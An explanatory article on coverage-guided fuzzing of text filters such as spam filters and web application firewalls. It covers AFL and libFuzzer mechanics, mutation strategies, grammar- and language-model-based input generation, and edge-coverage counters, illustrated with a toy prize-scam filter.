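# Coverage-guided fuzzing of text classifiers and filters

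## Text filters and the fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which one program, the fuzzer, runs another, the target, on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the target each input exercises, and it keeps any input that reaches a new part as a starting point for further inputs. The technique developed around file parsers and similar code, where failure usually means a crash.

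A text filter is a program that reads a text and returns a verdict of pass or block. Operators use filters to keep out spam, abusive comments and attacks on websites. A filter can crash like any other software, but it can also run normally and return the wrong answer, which early fuzzers could not detect.

### From message to verdict

A typical filter that receives the message "Congratulations, WINNER! Collect your prize" first normalises the text, converting it to a standard form with lower-case letters, one character encoding and perhaps no formatting codes. "WINNER" becomes "winner". This step can cause errors with words such as the German "fügen" in SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter. The letter ü takes up one byte in the older ISO-8859-1 encoding and two in UTF-8, so a rule with the one-byte letter never matches if the installation converts mail to UTF-8 first. The project advises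 rule writers to write every such rule for both encodings.

Next, the filter splits the text into tokens, which are words or, in many neural models, fragments of words. A splitter that cuts only at spaces leaves the exclamation mark attached in "winner!", so the token does not match the keyword "winner".

Then rules or a model examine the tokens. A rule is a fixed pattern, such as a keyword or a regular expression (a compact notation for a set of strings). A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give a text a score or a label. Many filters use both. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message and calls it spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. Its Bayesian classifier adds to the same total. Unspam, an email-testing vendor, lists default scores in *SpamAssassin Score Explained*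 that add 3.5 points for a spam probability of 99% and another 0.2 for 99.9%. With those scores, the classifier cannot bring a message to 5.0 by itself, so at least one hand-written rule must also match.

The filter reaches its verdict by checking whether the total score meets a threshold. Web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website, often work the same way. In the free rule set documented in OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds 2 to 5 points depending on its severity, and the firewall denies a request with 5 points or more. Version 4 kept both the severity scores and the threshold settings (OWASP CRS, 2026).

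Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate requests but misses more attacks, mostly of the kinds that few rules cover. At a threshold of 10, the firewall stops a request only after two critical matches or several lesser ones. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request, so a real attempt easily scores 15 or 20 points and is still blocked. A rare protocol attack may match a single rule, score exactly 5 and get through. The maintainers of the rule set recommend staying at 5 and object to vendors, including Cloudflare, that ship a much higher default. Operators of new installations still commonly start as high as 10,000 and lower the threshold in steps, because at first they worry more about blocking customers than about missing an attack.

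### Breaking and misjudging

A filter breaks when it crashes, hangs or becomes extremely slow. On 2 July 2019 a single firewall rule took down much of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects a large share of the world's websites. The rule contained a badly written regular expression that caused excessive backtracking. The matching program tried and abandoned one partial match after another until the servers had no processor time left.

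A different fault caused an outage on 5 December 2025, when about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic ran into errors for some 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a bug that had been in the firewall's rules module for years. When engineers switched off a certain type of rule, the code skipped the rule but still looked for its results. Because a configuration change triggered the bug, a fuzzer that varied only the messages would never have found it.

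A filter misjudges a text when it runs normally to the end but returns the wrong verdict. Passing a malicious text is a miss (a false negative), and blocking a harmless one is a false alarm (a false positive).

The two kinds of failure can overlap, depending on what happens to traffic when the filter breaks. In December 2025, Cloudflare's servers answered every affected request with an error, which for the visitor amounts to a false alarm. The company then said that, when a configuration file is corrupt, its software would instead fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. This keeps websites up, but if an operator also passes texts that crash the scoring step, any such text gets past the filter.

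### Where fuzzing came from

In the late 1980s, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm. Rain on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands, and some of them crashed basic system programs. He assigned the problem as a graduate class project in the autumn of 1988, and the university still keeps the assignment online. Miller, Fredriksen and So reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989) and published them in a journal in December 1990. IFIP Working Group 10.4 credits the paper with launching the field of fuzzing (*Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award*, 2022).

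The researchers used a program named fuzz to generate streams of random characters, which they fed to 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. Between 24% and 33% of the utilities on each system crashed or hung. Many of the bugs were in ordinary text handling. The equation formatter eqn, for example, was written for seven-bit character codes. When it received an eight-bit character, it computed a negative number and used it as a table index, which pointed outside the table.

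Miller and colleagues sorted every run into one of three outcomes: crash, hang or success. They counted a run as a success if the program ended normally, and they did not check whether its output was correct. A spam filter that let every spam message through would therefore have succeeded on every run, as long as it never crashed or hung.

Random characters also rarely get far into a program. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual of a fuzzer that ships with the Clang compiler, demonstrates this with a target that crashes only if the input begins with "HI!" and checks the three characters one at a time. A fuzzer that draws three bytes at random hits the combination once in 256 × 256 × 256 tries, or about 16.8 million. With coverage, the fuzzer can see that an input starting with H gets one check further, so it stores that input and mutates it to look for the next character. If every mutation put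 a random value into the right byte, the search would take 3 × 256 = 768 tries on average.

Real mutations often change the wrong byte, and the logged run, which started from an empty corpus, crashed soon after input 1,832. Coverage was only part of the reason the fuzzer found the crash, since libFuzzer by default also observes the values that the program compares and uses them to guide its mutations.

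Michał Zalewski brought this kind of feedback into wide use in 2013 with Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL). He names his forerunners in AFL++'s *Historical Notes*. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy used coverage to choose good test files from a large collection before fuzzing them blindly, and Jared DeMott presented a fuzzer that tried to find one file with the greatest possible coverage. AFL instead keeps every input that does something new, however small. This is more useful for filters because a long text that matched every keyword on a list would have excellent coverage but be a poor place to start looking for misses.

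Zalewski also insisted on speed. In his view, a method that makes each run ten times more likely to find a bug but a hundred times slower is not worth using.

LibFuzzer applied the same principle inside a single process. The tester links it to the code under test, and it repeatedly calls one function with new data. Google archived AFL's repository in March 2024, and a community version, AFL++, continues its development. LibFuzzer's original authors have moved to another engine, and it now receives little beyond bug fixes. In *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out that researchers often build on AFL as it stands, although many of its internal choices remain untested.

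### The loop

Simplified, a coverage-guided fuzzer does this:

```
corpus = seed inputs
seen   = coverage of the seed inputs

repeat until time runs out:
    parent = pick a stored input from corpus
    mutant = mutate(parent)
    result, coverage = run(target, mutant)

    if oracle(mutant, result) reports a fault:
        save mutant for a person to examine

    if coverage contains anything not in seen:
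        add mutant to corpus
        add coverage to seen
```

The seed corpus is the set of stored inputs, and a mutant is a changed copy of one of them. In AFL and similar fuzzers, coverage is roughly the set of jumps between blocks of code that an input causes. The oracle is the check that decides whether the target behaved wrongly.

The two "if" statements are independent, because an input can reveal a fault without reaching new code, or reach new code without revealing a fault. Without the second "if", the loop is a blind fuzzer, which doesn't use the results of its runs to choose later inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) fits a wide range of tools, including some that never update their stock of inputs, into a general loop of this kind.

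Even a simple oracle such as a timeout depends on the choice of limit. AFL counts a run as a hang after one second by default, while libFuzzer waits 1,200 seconds. A mail filter that took a minute to process one message would be a serious problem for its operator, but libFuzzer would at most save the message as a slow input, and would not count it as a failure unless the tester lowered the limit. An oracle can also detect errors that would not crash the target on their own. Zalewski recommends adding a line that makes the target abort when, for example, two arithmetic libraries return different results for the same input.

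The loop also needs many runs. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* recommends more than 500 a second and says a job usually takes days or weeks. A keyword filter easily reaches that rate, but a large neural classifier may not.

How much of the loop a tester can use depends on how much of the target they can observe. Manès and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box fuzzers, including Miller's, use only the program's inputs and outputs. White-box fuzzers analyse the program's internals, typically by collecting the conditions that a run passed through and solving them for an input that would take another branch, which is thorough but slow. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL take light measurements at run time, chiefly of coverage. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry. With filters, the level of access often depends on ownership. A company can insert measuring code into its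 own spam filter, but a customer who rents one over the internet gets only a verdict and perhaps a score.

### A toy filter

A filter against prize scams, small enough to trace by hand, shows where the loop runs into trouble. It has six blocks of code:

```
A  lowercase the text, split it into words at spaces, set score to 0
B  take the next word
      "prize" or "winner" exactly:       go to C
      any other word:                    go to D
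      no words left, score 3 or more:    go to E
      no words left, score below 3:      go to F
C  add 2 to score, go back to B
D  do nothing, go back to B
E  return "block"
F  return "pass"
```

Scores rise in steps of 2, so a text needs two listed words to reach the threshold of 3, and a threshold of 4 would give the same verdicts.

| Text | Blocks in order | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
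| good morning | A B D B D B F | 0 | pass, correctly |
| Winner claim prize | A B C B D B C B E | 4 | block, correctly |
| prize for winner | A B C B D B C B E | 4 | block; a false alarm if it comes from a school newsletter |
| winner! prize! | A B D B D B F | 0 | pass; a miss if it comes from a scammer |

The texts "good morning" and "winner! prize!" make the filter run the same blocks in the same order. If the corpus already holds "good morning", a fuzzer that looks only at executed code discards "winner! prize!", although it is exactly the sort of text the tester hopes to find. Fuzzing inherited from parsers the idea that new behaviour means newly executed code. This works poorly for filters and even worse for neural classifiers, which run nearly the same instructions whatever the words are.

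The other question is how a machine can detect a wrong verdict. "Pass" is a legal output, and the filter returns it without raising an error. A person who reads the message and knows who sent it can see the mistake. A program that could do this reliably would solve the problem, but it could also replace the filter.

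## How a fuzzer makes new text inputs

A fuzzer can find an input that a filter misses only if its mutations can produce that input. AFL's mutations come from work on image and archive files. They treat an input as a sequence of bytes, without regard to letters or words, which makes them fast and lets them work on any format. For text, testers have added mutations that change keywords, grammar and wording.

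### Changing bytes

AFL mutates each stored input in several stages, which run in a fixed order. The early stages are deterministic, so the same input always yields the same mutants. In *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), Zalewski counted the new execution paths that each stage found per million mutants, leaving out any that an earlier stage could have found.

| Stage | What AFL does at each position | New paths per million mutants | Runs per byte of input |
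|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | inverts 1 bit, then 2 in a row, then 4 in a row | about 70, 20 and 10 | 8 for each of the three passes |
| Byte flips | inverts 1, 2 or 4 whole bytes | about 30 | about 1 for each of the three passes |
| Small additions | adds or subtracts up to 35 | 2 to 8 | about 20 |
| "Interesting" integers | writes in a value that often causes trouble, such as -1, 256 or 1024 | 2 to 5 | about 30 |

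Together these stages take about 77 runs per byte of a stored input. A 100-byte message needs 7,700 runs, and a 10,000-byte e-mail needs 770,000, which take about 26 minutes at 500 runs a second. AFL reduces this by detecting which bytes have no effect on the execution path and skipping them in the remaining deterministic stages. For wordy, human-readable formats, this cuts the number of runs by 10 to 40% with no appreciable loss of coverage, according to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which its maintainers describe as rather outdated.

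Zalewski measured his yields on formats such as JPEG and gzip, whose files store sizes and offsets as integers. Prose has no such fields. Adding 1 to the letter "e" gives "f", so on a message the addition stage amounts to replacing one letter with another. Writing -1 as a single byte gives the value 255, which never occurs in valid UTF-8.

After the deterministic stages, AFL runs havoc, a loop of random changes. It picks a number of operations, a power of two between 1 and 64, and applies them in sequence to the same copy. The operations include the small changes described above, setting a byte to a random value, and deleting, duplicating or overwriting blocks of up to about 1,000 bytes. Unlike the deterministic stages, havoc can therefore change the length of a text. In Zalewski's tests, it typically found at least as many new paths as all the deterministic stages combined.

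As a last resort, AFL splices two stored inputs by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other, then puts the result through a short round of havoc. For example, cutting "Lunch is at noon" and "Please send the file" after the ninth byte gives "Lunch is nd the file". Zalewski found that splicing usually added about 20% more paths.

AFL++ switched off the deterministic stages by default in version 3.00c, after tests on FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers, showed that AFL did significantly better without them. Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues (2025) point out that these stages could take up to millions of runs for one input, against fewer than 128,000 for havoc. Their tool, MendelFuzz, brings the stages back in a form that needs fewer runs, by identifying the stored inputs and bytes that matter most and enumerating changes only there. On FuzzBench and Magma, a collection of real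 programs with known bugs, they found that MendelFuzz beat leading fuzzers, whether those ran with or without the old stages. It also found eight new vulnerabilities in programs that others had already fuzzed thoroughly.

According to AFL++'s *Changelog*, this pruned deterministic stage became the default in version 4.20c. Version 4.31c disabled splicing by default because research had shown it to be counterproductive. Recent versions therefore run the pruned stage and then havoc, and they splice only if the tester asks for it or if two full cycles through the queue produce nothing new.

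Two other AFL++ settings matter for filters. The tester can declare the input to be text instead of using the default generic mode. Since version 4.08c, AFL++ also starts with mutations that tend to reach new paths. After ten minutes without a find, it switches to mutations that tend to cause crashes. A tester looking for wrong verdicts has little use for this switch and can disable it.

### What happens to a sentence

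"The café opens at nine." has 23 characters but takes 24 bytes in UTF-8. Each unaccented letter, space and full stop is a single byte with a value below 128, so its highest bit is 0. The letter é takes two bytes, 195 and 169. Bytes of 128 and above are valid only in multi-byte groups, and the first byte of a group determines how many must follow.

The sentence is 24 bytes long, so it has 192 possible single-bit flips. Of these, 28 produce invalid UTF-8, 22 by setting the highest bit of a one-byte character and six by damaging the é. The other 164 produce valid text, but most are misspellings. For example, flipping each bit of the "e" in "opens" in turn gives six misspellings ("opdns", "opgns", "opans", "opmns", "opuns" and "op%ns"), one invalid character, and "opEns", which is the same word with a capital letter.

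Inverting whole bytes breaks the encoding more often. All 24 one-byte inversions of this sentence break it, because inverting a byte always inverts its highest bit. Havoc increases the risk by applying several changes to the same input. If each change had a 10% chance of breaking the encoding, independently of the others, 43% of mutants with eight changes would still be validly encoded, but only about 0.1% of those with 64.

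If the filter has a strict decoder, it rejects a broken text at once, so every such mutant ends in the same error branch without testing the rules or the classifier. A lenient decoder replaces the bad byte with a substitute character and continues, but the damaged word then rarely matches anything. Such inputs can still test the decoder itself. The crash that Miller and colleagues found in the formatter eqn needed such an eight-bit character.

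Blind changes occasionally produce a useful input. A space and an exclamation mark differ by a single bit, so one flip can turn "Winner claim prize" into "Winner!claim prize". The toy filter against prize scams splits text only at spaces and blocks it at a score of 3. It splits the changed message into "winner!claim" and "prize", gives it a score of 2 and lets it through. The fuzzer has produced a miss, but the byte stage has no way to detect it.

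### Dictionaries

A fuzzer that changes single bytes has almost no chance of writing a whole keyword into a text that lacks one. A dictionary is a list of tokens, such as keywords or punctuation, that the fuzzer inserts into an input or uses to overwrite part of it. Testers can supply the list, and AFL can also collect tokens automatically.

AFL does this by looking for a run of neighbouring bytes that all change the execution path in the same way when it flips them. Such a run suggests that the program compares the whole run with a fixed value. The toy filter shows how this works. Suppose AFL flips the lowest bit of each byte of "Winner claim prize" in turn:

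| Changed byte | Blocks the toy filter runs |
|---|---|
| none | A B C B D B C B E |
| any letter of "Winner" | A B D B D B C B F |
| the space after "Winner" | A B D B C B F |
| any letter of "claim" | A B C B D B C B E, as before |
| the space after "claim" | A B C B D B F |
| any letter of "prize" | A B C B D B D B F |

Changing any letter of "Winner" has the same effect, and so does changing any letter of "prize". Changing the letters of "claim" has no effect. AFL can therefore identify the two listed words without access to the list.

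Using dictionary tokens is harder because the fuzzer can insert them without spaces around them. Inserting "prize" into "good morning" can give "good prizemorning" or "goodprize morning", and the toy filter doesn't recognise "prize" in either. A tester who knows how the filter splits text would add the token to the dictionary with a space on each side.

Dictionaries work well for formal languages. According to AFL++'s documentation, AFL combines tokens at random and keeps the combinations that reach new code, which quickly builds up valid JavaScript, SQL or XML. This automatic search depends on the program comparing text with fixed values, which AFL++ can also read directly from the comparisons. A neural classifier makes no such comparisons outside its tokeniser, so AFL++ finds few words this way and the tester has to supply them.

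### Mutation by grammar

For heavily structured inputs, tokens in random order are mostly rubbish, and the parser throws them out early. Firewalls face such inputs all the time in the form of queries, JSON and HTML. A grammar-aware fuzzer works from a set of rules for the format. For a small query language, the rules might be these, with braces marking a part that may occur any number of times or not at all:

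```
query      = "SELECT" column "FROM" table "WHERE" condition
condition  = comparison { "AND" comparison }
comparison = column operator value
```

The fuzzer parses each stored query into a tree, with the whole query at the root and one branch for each part. Take two stored queries:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE year > 1990
SELECT name FROM cafes WHERE city = 'Graz' AND seats < 20
```

In both trees the part after WHERE is a branch of the type "condition". The fuzzer cuts that branch out of the query about books and puts in the one from the query about cafés:

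```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE city = 'Graz' AND seats < 20
```

The result must be grammatical because the fuzzer replaced one condition with another. Splicing the raw bytes after position 15 instead gives "SELECT title FRM cafes WHERE ...", and a parser stops at the unknown word "FRM". The fuzzer can also make smaller changes to the tree, such as deleting "AND seats < 20", repeating it, or generating a new comparison in its place.

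A grammar does not guarantee that an input makes sense. If the table of books has no city column, a database will reject the query, but a firewall that only parses requests will still check it against its rules.

Nautilus and Superion, both from 2019, combined grammars with coverage feedback. Nautilus regenerates branches of an input's tree, swaps branches between stored inputs, repeats recursive parts of the tree, and applies AFL's byte changes to the leaves. It cannot start from existing files. Superion adds tree swaps and token replacement to AFL's own mutations, but it parses inputs repeatedly while fuzzing, which slows it down. These descriptions come from *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* (Hodován and Kiss, 2026), which says in its introduction that Superion does not accept existing files but later says that it does. Only the later statement is consistent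 with Superion parsing inputs while fuzzing.

Grammarinator reads grammars in the format of ANTLR, a widely used parser generator for which volunteers maintain several hundred grammars. It can parse human-written files into trees and mutate those. In the 2026 version, AFL++ reports every input that reaches something new, and Grammarinator adds all the branches of that input's tree to a pool. To mutate a tree, it replaces a branch with a compatible one from the pool or inserts an additional one where the grammar allows repetition. It prefers branches that have appeared rarely. Because the pool holds branches from the whole campaign, a compatible branch is much easier to find there than in a single randomly chosen tree.

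Hodován and Kiss tested the combination on JerryScript, a JavaScript engine. They reduced its 1,167 test files to 256 seeds with the same coverage and ran each fuzzer five times for 48 hours. AFL++ with Grammarinator reached the most code and found the most distinct crashes. Plain AFL++ came next in coverage, ahead of both libFuzzer set-ups. AFL++ with GrammarMutator, a plug-in that uses Nautilus's mutations, came last. GrammarMutator had to start from 256 inputs it had generated itself.

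So byte changes with good seeds and a dictionary beat grammar changes without human-written seeds. This doesn't show that seeds always matter more than grammar, because the two grammar tools also differ in other ways and there was only one target. The evidence for the pool is stronger. Among Grammarinator's mutations, replacing branches with ones from the pool produced by far the most new coverage, although Hodován and Kiss have not published a test with the pool removed.

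A grammar can also assign a probability to each option in a rule. *Evolutionary Grammar-Based Fuzzing* (Eberlein, Noller and colleagues, 2020) presents EvoGFuzz, a tool that parses sample files and counts how often each rule takes each option. If 80 of 100 conditions in the sample contain a single comparison, that option gets a probability of 0.8. The tool then generates new files with these probabilities and selects those that raise an exception or have a complex structure. It relearns the probabilities from the selected files, changes some of the probabilities at random, and repeats the cycle. On ten programs that read JSON, JavaScript or CSS, its median line coverage was up to 48% higher than that of a generator with fixed probabilities, and it exposed 11 distinct defects, five of which the other generator missed.

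These methods don't carry over directly to e-mails or comments. No grammar of English covers what people actually write, and swapping parts between two grammatical sentences can easily turn an advertisement into gibberish.

### Changes that aim to keep the meaning

A mutated input that gets past the filter counts as a miss only if it is still malicious, so changes that preserve its meaning are more useful to the tester than arbitrary ones. Meaning-preserving changes can be made to characters, words or whole sentences.

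| Level | Change | "The café opens at nine." becomes | Part of the filter it tests most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | letter case | THE CAFÉ opens at nine. | normalisation |
| Character | another encoding of the same letter | The café opens at nine. | normalisation |
| Word | synonym | The coffee shop opens at nine. | keyword rules, learned word weights |
| Word | another way of writing a number | The café opens at 9. | patterns |
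| Sentence | reordering | At nine, the café opens. | patterns that span several words |
| Sentence | paraphrase | You can get into the café from nine. | the classifier's grasp of meaning |

The second row looks unchanged because Unicode, the standard behind UTF-8, can represent é as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same. A program that compares bytes treats the two versions as different words. Mutants of this kind are always valid UTF-8, whereas flipping single bits can produce invalid text.

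Character changes are easy to make, and a few of them rarely change how a person reads the text. However, a good normaliser undoes many of them, and those mutants follow the same path as their parents. Wording changes get past the normaliser, but they need a list of synonyms or a language model, and they go wrong more often. For example, "shop" can replace "store" as a noun, but not as the verb in "store the files".

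Fuzzing makes such errors worse, because a mutant that enters the corpus becomes a parent of further mutants. A synonym list can lead from "quick" to "fast", from "fast" to "firm" and from "firm" to "company", though each step is defensible on its own. A tester can limit this drift by comparing each mutant with the original seed, not just with its parent. A mutation rule cannot ensure that the meaning has survived, so that needs a separate check.

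AFL++ has no such changes built in, but testers can add them. In *AFL++*, Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues describe an interface for custom mutators, which testers can write in C or prototype in Python. A custom mutation can replace AFL's mutations or join the random ones stacked in havoc, where AFL++ applies it with a 6% probability by default.

The same interface has a step that processes each mutant just before the run. Since version 4.02c, custom code in this step can make AFL++ skip the mutant, so a few lines that try to decode the text as UTF-8 are enough to keep invalid mutants from reaching the filter. At least one run should omit this check so that the filter's own decoder is tested on invalid text.

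### Language models as authors

A language model can write a text, reword one, or write a program that produces texts. ChatFuzz, a tool from 2023, used ChatGPT to produce variations of stored inputs. This method works particularly well for prose, and the same models can write whole phishing e-mails. But each variation requires a query to the model, so later systems have the model write a generator once and then run the generator without the model.

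SeedMind, described in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a language model the code through which the fuzzer calls the target and prompts it to write a Python script that generates test files. SeedMind runs the script 1,000 times and measures which branches the files reach. It then gives the model the functions that the files covered only in part, and prompts it first for suggestions and then for a better script. If a script crashes, SeedMind sends the model the error message so that it can repair the script.

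On 674 test set-ups from open-source projects, the generated files reached 89.3% of the coverage of the human-made collections with GPT-4o, 87.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shi and colleagues then gave three fuzzers the files from the Claude version and ran them on Magma, for 24 hours at a time. The numbers of bugs found were:

| Fuzzer | No seeds | SeedMind's seeds | Human-made seeds |
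|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 15 | 27 | 24 |
| Honggfuzz | 14 | 21 | 24 |
| AFL | 6 | 14 | 17 |

Seeds generated by language models were far better than none, but human seed collections did better with two of the three fuzzers. Generating the seeds cost an average of $0.48 per set-up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.69 with GPT-4o. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap has probably narrowed.

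*ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) evolves the generators themselves. It starts with a script that writes random characters. A language model makes new scripts from it by rewriting some lines, finishing a truncated script, or joining the top of one script to the bottom of another. Each of 50 rounds produces 200 new scripts, and ELFuzz keeps the ten that together cover the most code, because the ten with the highest individual coverage might all cover the same parts. This choice mattered more than any of the three kinds of alteration. Without it, the finished generators' coverage fell by between 6.6% and 62.5%, depending on the target.

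The model was CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, small even for its time. On cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas, the output the finished generator produced in ten minutes covered more than five times as many edges as that of competing tools. Chen and colleagues then used this output as seeds to fuzz cvc5 for 14 days with 30 parallel copies of AFL++. They found five new bugs, two of which the developers had since fixed.

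The advantage shrank on simple formats such as JSON and regular expressions, whose special symbols are mostly single characters. On these, the other tools caught up within the 24 hours, and ordinary mutation did well regardless of the seeds. Testing a firewall's JSON parser may therefore not require a resource-intensive generator.

Both systems aim for code coverage in ordinary programs. Neither experiment involved a spam or toxicity filter or checked whether a text kept its meaning. The results support using language models to get past parsers. Paraphrasing is more relevant to finding texts that a filter misses, but neither experiment tested it.

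### Speed against validity

Mutators that use more knowledge of text take longer to make each mutant, but more of their mutants reach the later stages of the filter. The useful measure is valid inputs per second, which is the share of mutants that are valid divided by the time needed to make and run one. The best balance therefore depends on the speed of the target. In an invented example, making a mutant takes 0.01 milliseconds with byte changes, 0.5 with a grammar and 100 with a language model.

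| Mutation | Share valid | Valid inputs per second, keyword filter (0.1 ms per run) | Valid inputs per second, neural classifier (100 ms per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte changes | 5% | 455 | 0.5 |
| Grammar | 80% | 1,333 | 8.0 |
| Rewording by a language model | 90% | 9 | 4.5 |

With a keyword filter, byte changes produce 50 times as many valid inputs as the language model, even though 95% of the changed inputs are invalid. With a slow classifier, the language model produces nine times as many valid inputs as byte changes, because running the classifier on an invalid input takes as long as generating a new one with the language model. A grammar produces the most valid inputs in both cases, but it works only for formats that have one. These counts also overstate how useful byte changes are, since a misspelt sentence is valid text but not a useful test.

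A fuzzer can combine these methods. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (Lin, 2025) describes a system that ran 1,200 inputs a second, or more than four million an hour. Its language model answered about 250 queries an hour, and 85% of the model's inputs were valid. Nearly all the runs used mutants that take little compute to make, and the model's inputs served as new starting points. The paper credits ELFuzz to the wrong authors and contains other errors, so these figures are best taken as orders of magnitude.

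Writing the generator in advance moves work to before the campaign. On the XML library libxml2, AFL++ with ELFuzz's seeds took 30 minutes to trigger three quarters of the planted bugs that it found in a day, and the next best tool took 78 minutes to trigger as many. But Chen and colleagues had spent 25.6 hours producing the generator. That much preparation isn't worthwhile for a single day of fuzzing. It makes more sense for a filter whose input format stays the same while its rules change every week, because the tester can run the same generator against each new version.

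## How code coverage reveals new behaviour

A fuzzer can run millions of mutants in an hour but keeps only a few as parents, so it needs a very fast way to test whether an input triggered new behaviour. AFL uses a table of counters, which the target fills in as it runs and the fuzzer reads afterwards.

### Three lines of code

When a tester compiles a program with AFL's tools, the compiler adds a few instructions at every branch point, where execution can continue in more than one way. AFL++ gives their effect as three lines. With simpler names and an invented block number, they are:

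```
block = 40213
counters[block ^ previous] += 1
previous = block >> 1
```

The first line loads the number of the current block. The compiler picks this number at random when it builds the program, and it stays the same in every run.

The second line uses XOR, written ^, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they differ. The program XORs the current block's number with the number the previous block stored, and uses the result as a position in a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. It then adds 1 to the counter at that position. Each counter therefore represents a jump from one block to another, called an edge.

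The third line shifts the current block's number one bit to the right, which halves it and drops any remainder, and saves the result for the next block. Without the shift, the table could not record the direction of a jump, because XOR gives the same result in either order. Suppose the table had only 16 slots, so that block numbers had four bits, and the compiler had picked 1010 for block B and 0110 for block C. Shifting turns these into 0101 and 0011.

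| Jump | Slot with the shift | Slot without it |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0110 ^ 0101 = 0011, slot 3 | 0110 ^ 1010 = 1100, slot 12 |
| C to B | 1010 ^ 0011 = 1001, slot 9 | 1010 ^ 0110 = 1100, slot 12 |
| B to B | 1010 ^ 0101 = 1111, slot 15 | 1010 ^ 1010 = 0000, slot 0 |
| C to C | 0110 ^ 0011 = 0101, slot 5 | 0110 ^ 0110 = 0000, slot 0 |

The last two rows matter for tight loops, in which a block jumps straight back to itself. Without the shift, all such loops in the program would share slot 0.

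Zalewski counted edges, the jumps between blocks, because a list of visited blocks doesn't show the order in which they ran. A run through A, B, C, D, E visits the same blocks as a run through A, B, D, C, E, but the first contains the jumps BC, CD and DE, and the second contains BD, DC and CE. In a mail filter, C might handle the plain-text part of a message and D the HTML part. Zalewski argues that security bugs come more often from unexpected transitions than from reaching a new block.

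### Counts and buckets

AFL also tracks roughly how many times a run takes each edge, sorting the counts into eight hit-count buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It records a change when a block runs twice instead of once, but not when a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, because 47 and 48 fall into the same bucket. AFL uses eight buckets partly for convenience, since one byte can then record which buckets an edge has reached, with one bit for each.

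The fuzzer keeps such a byte for every slot throughout the campaign. After each run it compares the new counts with this record and adds the input to the corpus if any edge has reached a bucket for the first time. Otherwise it discards the input, even if the run took a new path by combining edges and buckets from different earlier runs.

This restriction keeps the corpus small. If a filter handles each word in one of two ways, depending on whether the word is on a list, a 20-word message can take 2^20 (about a million) different paths through it. A fuzzer that stored one text for each path would have too many to work through.

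An ordinary one-byte counter can count only to 255, so at the 256th execution of an edge it returns to 0 and the edge appears never to have run. A filter that loops over words would trigger this with a message of exactly 256 ordinary words. Zalewski accepted the flaw because he considered it rare. Fioraldi and colleagues tried two remedies in AFL++. Freezing the counter at 255 made the fuzzer worse overall. Skipping zero, so that the counter goes from 255 to 1, improved both coverage and speed and became the default in AFL++.

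A time limit restricts which inputs the fuzzer keeps. AFL stops a run that takes more than about five times as long as a normal one, and AFL++ discards such inputs by default even if they reach new code, unless they are slow enough to count as hangs. If a filter normally needs 10 milliseconds, a message that reaches new code but takes 300 milliseconds is discarded. A tester who cares about slow messages has to raise the limit or switch on the option that keeps timeouts.

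The other condition is that the same text must produce the same counts every time. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, lists random numbers, timers, and data left over from earlier runs as the usual reasons why counts vary. LLVM cites the XML library libxml, which uses random numbers inside its hash tables. Similar inputs then produce very different counts, and the corpus swells with inputs that aren't really new. A spam filter that learns from each message, or stores its verdicts on recent ones, may also take a different path the second time it gets the same text. The tester should switch off such features or reset the filter between runs.

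### Two edges in one slot

Because AFL numbers blocks at random, two edges can end up in the same slot. If 10,000 edges are placed in the 65,536 slots one at a time, the chance of landing in an occupied slot rises from zero for the first edge to 14% for the last, when about 9,270 slots are full. The average chance is about 7%, so about 725 edges land in an occupied slot. Each of them shares it with an edge that was already there, so about 14% of the edges end up sharing a slot.

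By the same calculation, 1.5% of edges land on an occupied slot in a program with 2,000 edges, and 30% do in a program with 50,000. According to AFL++, zlib has about 2,000 branch points and libxml about 10,000.

A collision can make the fuzzer discard a mutant that takes a new edge, because another edge has already used the same slot and the counter may hold a value the fuzzer has seen before. In the toy filter, blocks E and F return the verdicts "block" and "pass", and every run ends in exactly one of them. If the compiler happened to give E and F the same random number, the edges from B to E and from B to F would share a slot, which would hold 1 after every run, and the table would no longer distinguish the two verdicts. The chance of this is only 1 in 65,536, but a large filter has many pairs of edges that could collide. Hit counts offer some accidental protection, because when a run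 takes both edges, their counts add up and the total may fall into a new bucket.

A larger table is the obvious remedy, but the fuzzer has to read the table after every run, and a table too big for the processor's fast memory slows down the whole campaign. Even a program with only 1,024 blocks has more than a million conceivable edges, according to AFL++'s *Map density*.

Current tools avoid collisions by counting only the edges that exist. The compiler can identify the jumps in the program, number them consecutively and give each its own counter. AFL++'s *afl-clang-lto* describes how this works when the compiler joins all parts of the program. Where necessary, the compiler inserts an extra block into an edge, and that block's counter counts the edge.

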